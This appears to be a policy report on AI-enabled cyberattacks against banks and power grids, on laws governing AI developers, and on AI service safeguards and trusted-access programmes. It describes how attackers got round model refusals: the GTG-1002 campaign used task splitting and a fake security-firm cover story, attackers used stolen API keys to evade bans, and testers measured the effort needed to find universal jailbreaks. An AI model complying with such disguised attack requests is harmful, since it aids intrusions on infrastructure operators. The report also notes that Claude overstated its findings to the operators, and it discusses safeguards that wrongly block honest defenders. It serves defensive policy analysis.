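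The thieves had spent months in the network learning how staff made payments, and accomplices had opened accounts to receive the money long before the theft. AI could help thieves learn payment procedures faster, but it is less useful for finding people who will collect stolen money and move it on. The loss was limited to the $81 million stolen, a large sum but one that a central bank can absorb without stopping anyone else's payments.

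The harm from an outage grows with its length and with the number of people who depend on the service. In late July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, a company that supplies banking systems to small Indian banks. The organisation that runs India's retail payment systems disconnected C-Edge to keep the infection from spreading. Nearly 300 banks lost access to those systems for about a day, and their customers could not withdraw cash from ATMs or make mobile payments. The banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payment volume, so most Indians would not have noticed, but customers who had no other bank lost these services entirely.

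Loss of confidence can do more harm than either. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a healthy bank can run out of cash if enough customers try to withdraw at once. A real attack, an accidental fault or a false rumour may prompt them to do so. In November 2026, a daylong Microsoft outage, bank outages and a leak of JPMorgan Chase customer data, among other incidents, led many Americans to fear a larger attack. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials had found no evidence of a connection between the incidents. This fear fell far short of a bank run, but it arose without anyone having to plan it.

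### How one firm's incident becomes everyone's

Many banks rely on payments from other banks to make their own. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $100 million by noon, and B plans to use it to pay Bank C. If an attack stops A's systems, B has to borrow the money or pay late, even though B wasn't attacked. A central bank can lend to B for a few hours, but this is harder when many banks are short at once and nobody knows which of them will recover.

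A shared supplier can cause many banks to fail at once. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance per year of an attack that stops their payments for a day. On average, one bank a year has such an outage. If the attacks are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is below one in a million. If the 1% is instead the chance that an attack disables a supplier they all use, the average is still one bank outage a year, but in one year out of a hundred, on average, all 100 banks stop on the same day. Customers then have no working bank to turn to, so the harm is much more than a hundred times that of a single outage.

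Power companies share suppliers too. In October 2026, a suspected cyber incident at CUSI, a billing supplier, disrupted payments to utilities in several US states (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). A map of power lines would not show this connection. Thapa and colleagues note that organisations with no physical link may also depend on the same AI model or data source.

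Corrupted records could be harder to recover from than an outage. After an ordinary outage, a bank restarts its systems and the balances are still correct. If an attacker has been changing balances for weeks, the recent backups also contain false figures. The bank has to go back to a clean copy and reconstruct every later payment, partly from other banks' records. Until it finishes, it cannot be sure what it owes, and other banks may hesitate to deal with it. A quick restart could spread the false figures to its partners. The attacker would need to understand the bank's accounting well enough to avoid detection by its routine comparisons with other banks' records, much as a saboteur has to understand a power plant.

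Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about the scale of AI-enabled attacks than about new kinds of attack. Their International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, describes three main channels through which AI could make such crises more likely.

- Many institutions use the same software. If AI finds a flaw in it, attackers can exploit the flaw at many of them before they install the patch.
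- Many also buy essential services from the same few cloud and AI companies, so an attack on one supplier can stop all its customers.
- Fake voices, documents and news are now cheap to produce in bulk, which makes fraud easier and can undermine trust in banks, especially when markets are already nervous.

The software channel would make my hypothetical hundred banks less independent of each other, even if they shared no supplier. An attacker used to need time to work through them, so later victims could patch their systems after the first ones raised the alarm. With AI, one group might reach most of them within a few days.

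Adrian and colleagues describe how a crisis could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. The disruptions they cite, in the euro area's TARGET payment services in 2025 and the Bank of England's payment system in 2023, were technical failures. These failures show that a payment outage can spill over into financial markets, but not that AI makes an attack of that size feasible. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. AI may explain part of that drop, but most of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malware and moved through authorised routes, which an intruder with a stolen password can use without AI.

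Adrian and colleagues expect poorer countries to be more exposed, because their banks often depend on small software vendors that are slow to issue patches. Custom-built software may offer some protection, since AI seems to be less effective against it. They also note that banks already use AI to detect intrusions and fraud. They warn governments not to rely only on limiting access to a few powerful tools, and put more weight on containing breaches and recovering from them.

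### Where AI saves labour

AI helps attackers most with tasks that involve reading, writing code and retrying, as long as a failed attempt has few consequences. It helps less when they need facts about a specific plant or bank, or people on site. The ratings in the table refer to the evidence about AI's contribution, not to how dangerous each stage is.

| Stage | Where AI saves skilled labour | Where AI adds little | Evidence |
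|---|---|---|---|
| Both: entering the office network | Writing convincing messages, finding exposed systems and known flaws | When the attacker already has a working password | Moderate. Attackers use AI for this, but its share of successful break-ins is unclear |
| Both: moving through the office network | Mapping systems, writing and repairing tools, sorting stolen data | When defenders notice and respond quickly | Strong for undefended networks, from AISI's tests and Monterrey |
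| Grid: finding a way to the control network | Recognising which servers lead to industrial equipment | When passwords are good and the networks are well separated | Moderate. One detailed real case, which failed |
| Grid: gaining control of equipment | Writing scripts for exposed controllers | Adapting difficult exploits without an expert, at least with early 2026 models | Moderate for scripts, from the US agencies. Limited for exploits, from Forescout's single experiment |
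| Grid: causing lasting physical damage | Probably reading stolen manuals and diagrams | Learning how one plant really behaves, preventing repair by hand | Weak. Mostly inference from attacks without a known AI role |
| Bank: stealing money | Probably learning payment procedures, impersonating staff or customers | Recruiting people to receive and move the money | Moderate for impersonation, weak for large thefts from a bank's own systems |
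| Bank: stopping payments or corrupting records | Finding flaws in software that many banks share | Understanding one bank's accounts and checks | Strong for finding flaws, weak for causing a systemic outage |
| Bank: undermining confidence | Producing fake messages, voices and news in bulk | Making depositors believe them and act | Weak. The IMF describes the mechanism but does not show that it has caused a bank run |

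## What do current laws ask of AI developers, and can testing before release prevent an attack?

A law on AI developers can require a developer to assess before release how much its model would help an attacker, and to act on the results. California, New York and the European Union have binding laws. The United States has a presidential order and an accord with six companies, both voluntary, and Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. No law on AI developers would have changed the default passwords that attackers partly relied on when they hit Poland's wind farms.

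The binding laws cover models mainly according to how much computation was used to train them, which officials can check without running any tests. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. Computation is only a rough guide to hacking ability, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount. The presidential order instead covers models based on how well they do in cyber tests.

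| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it asks | Binding? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Up to 30 days of early government access to models with strong cyber abilities | No | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | No | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report risks at release, report serious incidents | Yes | $1 million per violation |
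| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same companies | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes, but its code of practice is optional | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
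| British testing agreements | Companies that agree to take part | Give AISI access for testing | No | None |

### The executive order and its August deadline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

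The 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model, not directly before its public release. The order sets no minimum time between those two releases, although that period is when companies outside government would have the model before the public does.

The order also disclaims any power to require a licence or approval for a new model. The legal journal Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have required this without a basis in statute. The order provides for punishing only attackers, by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

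Two other provisions are aimed more directly at power companies and banks. One directs CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, to make security tools easier to get, including covered models "where appropriate". The intended users include community banks and local utilities. The other creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse cannot compel a vendor to write a patch or a utility to install one. The clearinghouse's funding is unclear because the Treasury did not specifically request any for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

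The agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the arrangements for early access. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

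### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

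The signatories set dates for these steps in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

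An auditor could discover that a company has skipped its cyber tests or ignored the results. But neither the accord's four layers nor the December dates set a level of hacking ability at which a company must hold a model back. The White House statement on the controls, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is mostly about models that enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a different danger from a customer deliberately using a model to attack a bank.

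### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. They must follow this framework, and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new or substantially modified model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Each developer decides what level counts as dangerous, and the law doesn't forbid releasing a model that reaches it.

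The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most attacks so far. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Expert-level help to a human attacker counts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for hacking.

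So the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility would not have counted as a catastrophe under SB 53, even if it had succeeded on a huge scale, as long as a person was directing Claude. The Bangladesh Bank thieves stole $81 million, far below the law's threshold. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted hours and would probably not have qualified either. SB 53 doesn't require developers to test for these lesser harms, though many do.

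New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions, but the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks in the state. A report could therefore reach officials who know which banks to warn, although the Act doesn't guarantee this.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create national rules and temporarily displace certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Tech Policy Press reports that it would also introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

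### Europe's broader definition and Britain's agreements

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its general wording would leave a developer unsure what to test, so the European Commission published a code of practice with the details in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, but if it doesn't follow the code, it has to show compliance another way.

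Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory of the code's safety chapter must assess. The code defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covers making such attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, thereby including the help to human attackers that SB 53 leaves out. A signatory tests the model against capability levels it set in advance and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the results to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model.

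The company still decides whether to release a model, since the Act doesn't require approval first. But the Commission can demand information, run its own tests and, as a last resort, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

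The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code gives signatories two days to make an initial report of such disruption after they learn that their model was involved. After a blackout, investigators might need weeks to find out whether the attackers used AI, and longer to identify the model. The report would probably come too late for the first victim, but it might help the group's other planned targets.

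Britain relies on developers' cooperation. In 2024 its government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by early 2026. AISI tests models that companies choose to share and has no power to stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many leading developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but there is no legal penalty for breaking that promise.

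### From a test result to a substation

All these arrangements depend on tests to reveal a model's dangerous abilities, but a test can miss one by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of taking over a certain kind of network on each attempt. A tester who runs it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no successes and may conclude that the model isn't dangerous. An attacker who runs it fifty times against undefended networks of that kind has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A success in a test is therefore strong evidence that a model is dangerous, while a run of failures is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

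A bank or power company may never hear about the test results. The executive order allows agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that provision doesn't mention infrastructure operators. Anyone can read the summaries published under SB 53, but they describe a model's general ability. A bank might decide to spend more on fast patching after reading them, but it would not learn which of its programs has a flaw.

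If a test result crosses a threshold, the developer or the government can delay or restrict the release, or warn people. A delay does little unless someone uses the time to fix vulnerabilities, because a twelve-day delay prevents at most twelve days of attacks using the model, about 3% of a year.

Suppose that on the fifth day of a 30-day review, government testers use the model to find a flaw in a program that banks and power companies both use. The program's maker needs three weeks to write a patch, so it is ready on day 26. A bank that installs the patch within two days fixes the flaw before the trusted partners receive the model. A power company that runs the program on a control system may have to wait two months for its next planned outage, until about day 86. By then the public may have the model too, and attackers will have had weeks to study the patch. In the meantime, the power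 company can cut off outside access to the program, but only if someone tells it to and it has the staff to do so.

Who benefits from a restricted release depends heavily on the choice of partners. A software maker with access can issue a patch that protects all its customers, including small utilities that have never heard of the release. A large bank can search its own systems for flaws, but other banks benefit only if it reports what it finds.

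A warning can help regardless of who else has access to the model. AISI had no legal power over the developer of the Astra models, yet its Zero Energy results led the NCSC to issue advice that any bank or power company could follow. In the United States, the law firm Skadden advised infrastructure companies to watch for guidance from CISA in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). A classified result could still inform such guidance, but operators would have to trust that the guidance was urgent without seeing the result.

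### The GPT-5.6 release

Early government access can change a model's release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI showed the government the model's capabilities and had planned to open it to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

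This is good evidence that officials can slow a release without a licensing law. It is weaker evidence that a cyber test slowed this one, because OpenAI cited a request in its announcement, not a test result, and the government's own classified tests were not due until August. A clearer example of a test changing a release came in April, when Anthropic decided, without being legally required to, to keep Mythos Preview from general release because of its own findings about the model's hacking ability.

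The benefit to power companies and banks is uncertain. For about twelve days, a criminal without access to a partner's account would have had to use another model. The partners could have looked for flaws in that time, but many vendors need longer than that to write and test a patch. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy also showed that the model was soon no longer the most dangerous one.

### Voluntary terms

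The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. The first gap looks small for now. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements.

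The government can also press a company that refuses. Two weeks before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both conclude that the voluntary scheme works as a licensing system in practice.

If they are right, the scheme covers more than its text suggests, but a bank can rely on it less than on a law. Officials can pressure one company and not another, or stop after an election. The Center for American Progress also worries that an administration could choose trusted partners for political reasons. A utility left out for such reasons would lose the early access the order is meant to encourage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former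 chief AI officer of the NSA, is more hopeful about self-regulation but argues that it needs government involvement to work.

### Secret criteria

In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition asked the president in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. The International Center for Law & Economics supported the order's voluntary approach but had warned in June that classified tests could favour established companies in this way (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

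There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could use a detailed list of attacks that work. But these reasons don't apply to the rule for deciding which models need a review. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, which officials could update. A smaller developer would then know when to contact the government, and a bank could ask a supplier whether its model had been reviewed.

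Conner also asks whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test. British operators, and American operators that read AISI's reports, would then lose some of the most detailed public warnings.

### Tests that age

A test result applies to one version of a model, with one set of tools, at one time. Later versions can be stronger, as happened with Mythos Preview. Outsiders can also improve a model's results after release by building a better scaffold. Because this doesn't change the model itself, it doesn't oblige the developer to report again under SB 53.

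Repeated testing is the obvious answer, and the EU code partly provides for it. Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. At the growth rate AISI measured in February 2026, the length of task the best models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a model that looked alarming at one review may be ordinary by the next.

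Tests also stop being useful for comparing models once the models pass them every time. GPT-6.2 Astra now always solves Zero Energy, so the range can't be used to measure whether the next model is better at hacking. Harder tests would need the live defenders and industrial equipment that Zero Energy lacked. They would cost more to build, but would give a power company a better idea of whether a model could get past its staff and reach its breakers.

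## Do the safeguards in AI services stop attackers?

If tests show that a model can break into networks, its developer can still sell it as long as safeguards keep customers from using it that way. A developer that hosts its own model can apply several layers of safeguards.

| Layer | What it covers | What it can miss | Cost to honest security workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far | Harmful tasks that look like legitimate work | The model declines to test their own systems |
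| Classifiers | Requests, answers and sometimes the model's internal activity | Attacks split into harmless-looking steps | Blocks on work that resembles an attack |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across many conversations | Work spread over several accounts or providers | Reviews and stricter limits after a false alarm |
| Identity checks | Who the customer is and what the work is for | Insiders, and thieves using a vetted account | Paperwork, delay, and no access for those who don't qualify |
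| Bans | Accounts already caught | Attackers who return with a new or stolen account | Loss of service after a mistake |
| Reports to victims and authorities | Attacks already detected | Victims the provider can't identify | Little, unless the provider mistakes an authorised test for an attack |

Refusals come from the model itself, while classifiers are separate AI systems that screen its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stages of screening. A fast classifier flags conversations related to hacking, then a slower reasoning model examines them and blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the answer if it seems about to become harmful.

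OpenAI also looks for users who combine permitted requests into a harmful project. It can make the model refuse more of their requests, ask them to apply for vetted access, or ban them. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because valuable defensive work can be flagged too. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows what share of attackers that is.

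Layered safeguards help most when they miss different requests. If refusals and classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But a cover story that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the classifier, in which case the classifier adds little protection.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented test of these layers against a real attacker. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

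The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take.

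Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. These figures measure effort, so they don't reflect how important it was that people chose the victims and designed the system.

Claude's results were also unreliable. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude's errors, the victims' defenses or Anthropic's intervention could explain the low number, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

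The attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities.

The case supports safeguards in one important way, because Anthropic could see that the same group was attacking about 30 organisations, while each victim could at best have noticed an intrusion into its own network. Anthropic could therefore warn a bank that had noticed nothing. Nobody would have seen the whole campaign if the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers.

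On the other hand, the group got past Claude's refusals with a simple cover story, and it was detected too late to prevent the first intrusions. Banning an account also does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that independent analysts found the group's tools unsophisticated and largely open source, so it could probably have rebuilt the system around a model other than Claude.

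### What attackers have done since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to criminals and lone activists. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations in sectors including energy and finance. It had Claude search continuously for flaws in network equipment and collected more than a dozen possible new ones in one month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed they could control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

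Many of these attackers avoided identity checks and bans by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A thief with a stolen key looks to the provider like the customer who owns it. One activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for about three weeks to attack others. Power companies and banks that use AI therefore have to protect their keys as carefully as their passwords.

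All of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its older or weaker models. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and points to their stronger safeguards. This fits the idea that safeguards explain why real attacks look less inventive than AISI's test results would suggest. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and only vetted organisations could use Mythos. Some attackers may also have escaped detection, or found that a cheaper model was good enough.

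### How much effort it takes to defeat them

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for every step. Testers often measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI's Xander Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting help with biological weapons took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes, so the longest times may not apply to hacking. The gains came from companies that worked on their safeguards, and Davies found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak.

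For hacking in particular, tests of four models in 2026 give a mixed picture.

- **GPT-5.5.** AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.
- **GPT-5.6.** OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. AISI nevertheless found some in every round of testing before release, a few of them within hours, as the security company Penligent reports from OpenAI's own documentation. OpenAI fixed those, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.
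- **Fable 5.** About 100,000 attempts in a public competition, or an estimated 1,000 hours of work, produced no universal jailbreak and only two for particular tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Even so, a safeguard failure preceded the export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic's strongest models in June.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** Four private teams found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden tasks and met OpenAI's threshold for severity, although OpenAI let them see which safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then addressed.

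The later results look better, but they come from tests that the developers organised, with different testers and different definitions of success. Six hours of expert work would be a small obstacle for a ransomware group. A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, which would discourage many criminals but not a state. Developers have an advantage over power companies because they can fix a jailbreak for all their customers at once, without waiting for a planned outage.

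Safeguards that block most attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In Anthropic's automated tests, 5.4% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, compared with 56.6% on the older Opus 4.8. At the 5.4% rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Account monitoring therefore matters a great deal, because a ban after the third or fourth attempt would prevent the rest. However, most of the test tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

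### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

A bank's engineer and a thief could paste the same code into a model and ask it to find the flaws, though only the engineer has permission to test the bank's systems. Specialists call a capability like this dual-use.

Anthropic deals with this by sorting requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, and allow benign ones, such as installing patches and investigating an intrusion. Between them are high-risk dual uses, which it also blocks, and low-risk dual uses, many of which it allows. Searching for flaws can fall into either dual-use group. Anthropic lets Fable 5 look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but not for those that only a top expert or a stronger model would discover.

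The high-risk group includes security tests of industrial control systems and payment networks. The safeguards therefore block a utility that wants to test its own substation controllers, just as they block someone planning to attack them. Anthropic says it will keep these blocks until it has better ways to restrict access to users it knows are legitimate.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. These wrongly blocked requests can easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the honest ones. It stops 95 malicious requests and 1,998 honest ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are honest.

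Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those where the block is justified, according to The Hacker News (2026). But most customers never ask about hacking, so the rate for security workers could be much higher. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms with the later Fable 5.1, though that model still blocks some benign work.

How much an AI service helps can depend on who is using it. Defenders use working demonstrations of flaws to decide what to fix first. In OpenAI's results, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for such a demonstration by default, and 92% with the safeguards for vetted defenders. A large bank with a security team can apply for that access more easily than a small utility with one IT technician.

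Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that screening fails because an attacker can build a harmful result from steps that each look harmless, and because someone attacking thousands of targets can profit even if most attempts fail. They want defenders to develop their own hacking AI in controlled settings. GTG-1002 supports the point about harmless-looking steps, but its detection also shows that a provider can recognise the pattern by looking at many requests together.

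### What a legal duty would add

The leading developers already use all these layers, so a law that only required them would change little at those companies, though it could matter more for their competitors. AISI found that protection varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Stronger models don't automatically come with stronger safeguards, so a company that invests only in capability may sell a dangerous model with weak protection.

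Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. It expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic decided for itself that its new safeguards were sufficient and released Fable 5, a model of that class. A legal minimum standard for safeguards could give someone outside the company a say in that decision.

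Incident reports would help if they reached other possible victims. Anthropic voluntarily published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the campaign fell outside the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to report any detected attack on a bank or power company would cover such cases. It would also let one agency compare developers' reports and spot a group that had moved from one model to another.

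A rule requiring outside testers to check the final safeguards before release could close the gap that AISI met with GPT-5.5. AISI has no power to insist on such a check. Common tests would also make it possible to compare companies, which is hard to do with their own figures.

Under a liability rule, a bank that lost $20 million to thieves could seek compensation from the developer of the AI model they used, but it would first have to identify the model and show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped them. The developer could reply that the thieves would have used another model. Even if few banks won, the threat of a lawsuit could make a careless developer invest more in safeguards. It could also make careful developers block more honest work, since an engineer has little to sue over when a model refuses to help. Any legal standard would need to count wrongly blocked defenders as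 well as attackers who get through.

The main objection to such duties is that fixed rules become outdated. In mid-2025, a regulator might reasonably have required companies to screen every message for harmful content, but GTG-1002's messages looked harmless individually. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. Proving compliance with old rules also takes staff away from work on new protections.

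A law could instead require a result, such as safeguards that resist independent experts for a set time or a fix for a reported jailbreak within a set number of days. Those numbers would need regular updates too. Seven hours of resistance was a big improvement in 2025, but it would be a low standard for a model that can take over a company network by itself.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, rather than applying a fixed standard. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner detects it. A rule based on this comparison would adjust as technology improved, but the least careful developer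 could lower the standard for everyone. Once one company released a powerful model without safeguards, that model's abilities would count as widely available, and other companies would have less reason to block them.

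## Does limiting who can use the strongest models protect critical infrastructure?

A developer can give vetted defenders early access to a model, an approach called trusted access, instead of relying on safeguards to catch misuse. A software maker gets the model before attackers have anything as good, uses it to search its own code, and fixes the flaws it finds. By the time attackers have a comparable model, the banks and power companies that run this software have installed the patches, leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find.

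An attacker may need only one flaw, so the benefit of limiting access depends on how many flaws defenders fix first. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and a criminal group with a strong model has a 10% chance of finding each one. The group has an 88% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 85% if defenders fix two of the flaws first, and to 19% if they fix 18. The first few patches may help more than this suggests, because defenders probably start with the flaws that are easiest to find, which attackers would also probably find first. Even so, fixing nearly every flaw in one important program could protect a bank better than fixing a few flaws in each of many programs.

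### Project Glasswing

The best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

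Most of the launch partners make technology that others depend on, so their patches can protect far more organisations than the project includes. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that some firewalls use. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic did not publish how many they had fixed, but some fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

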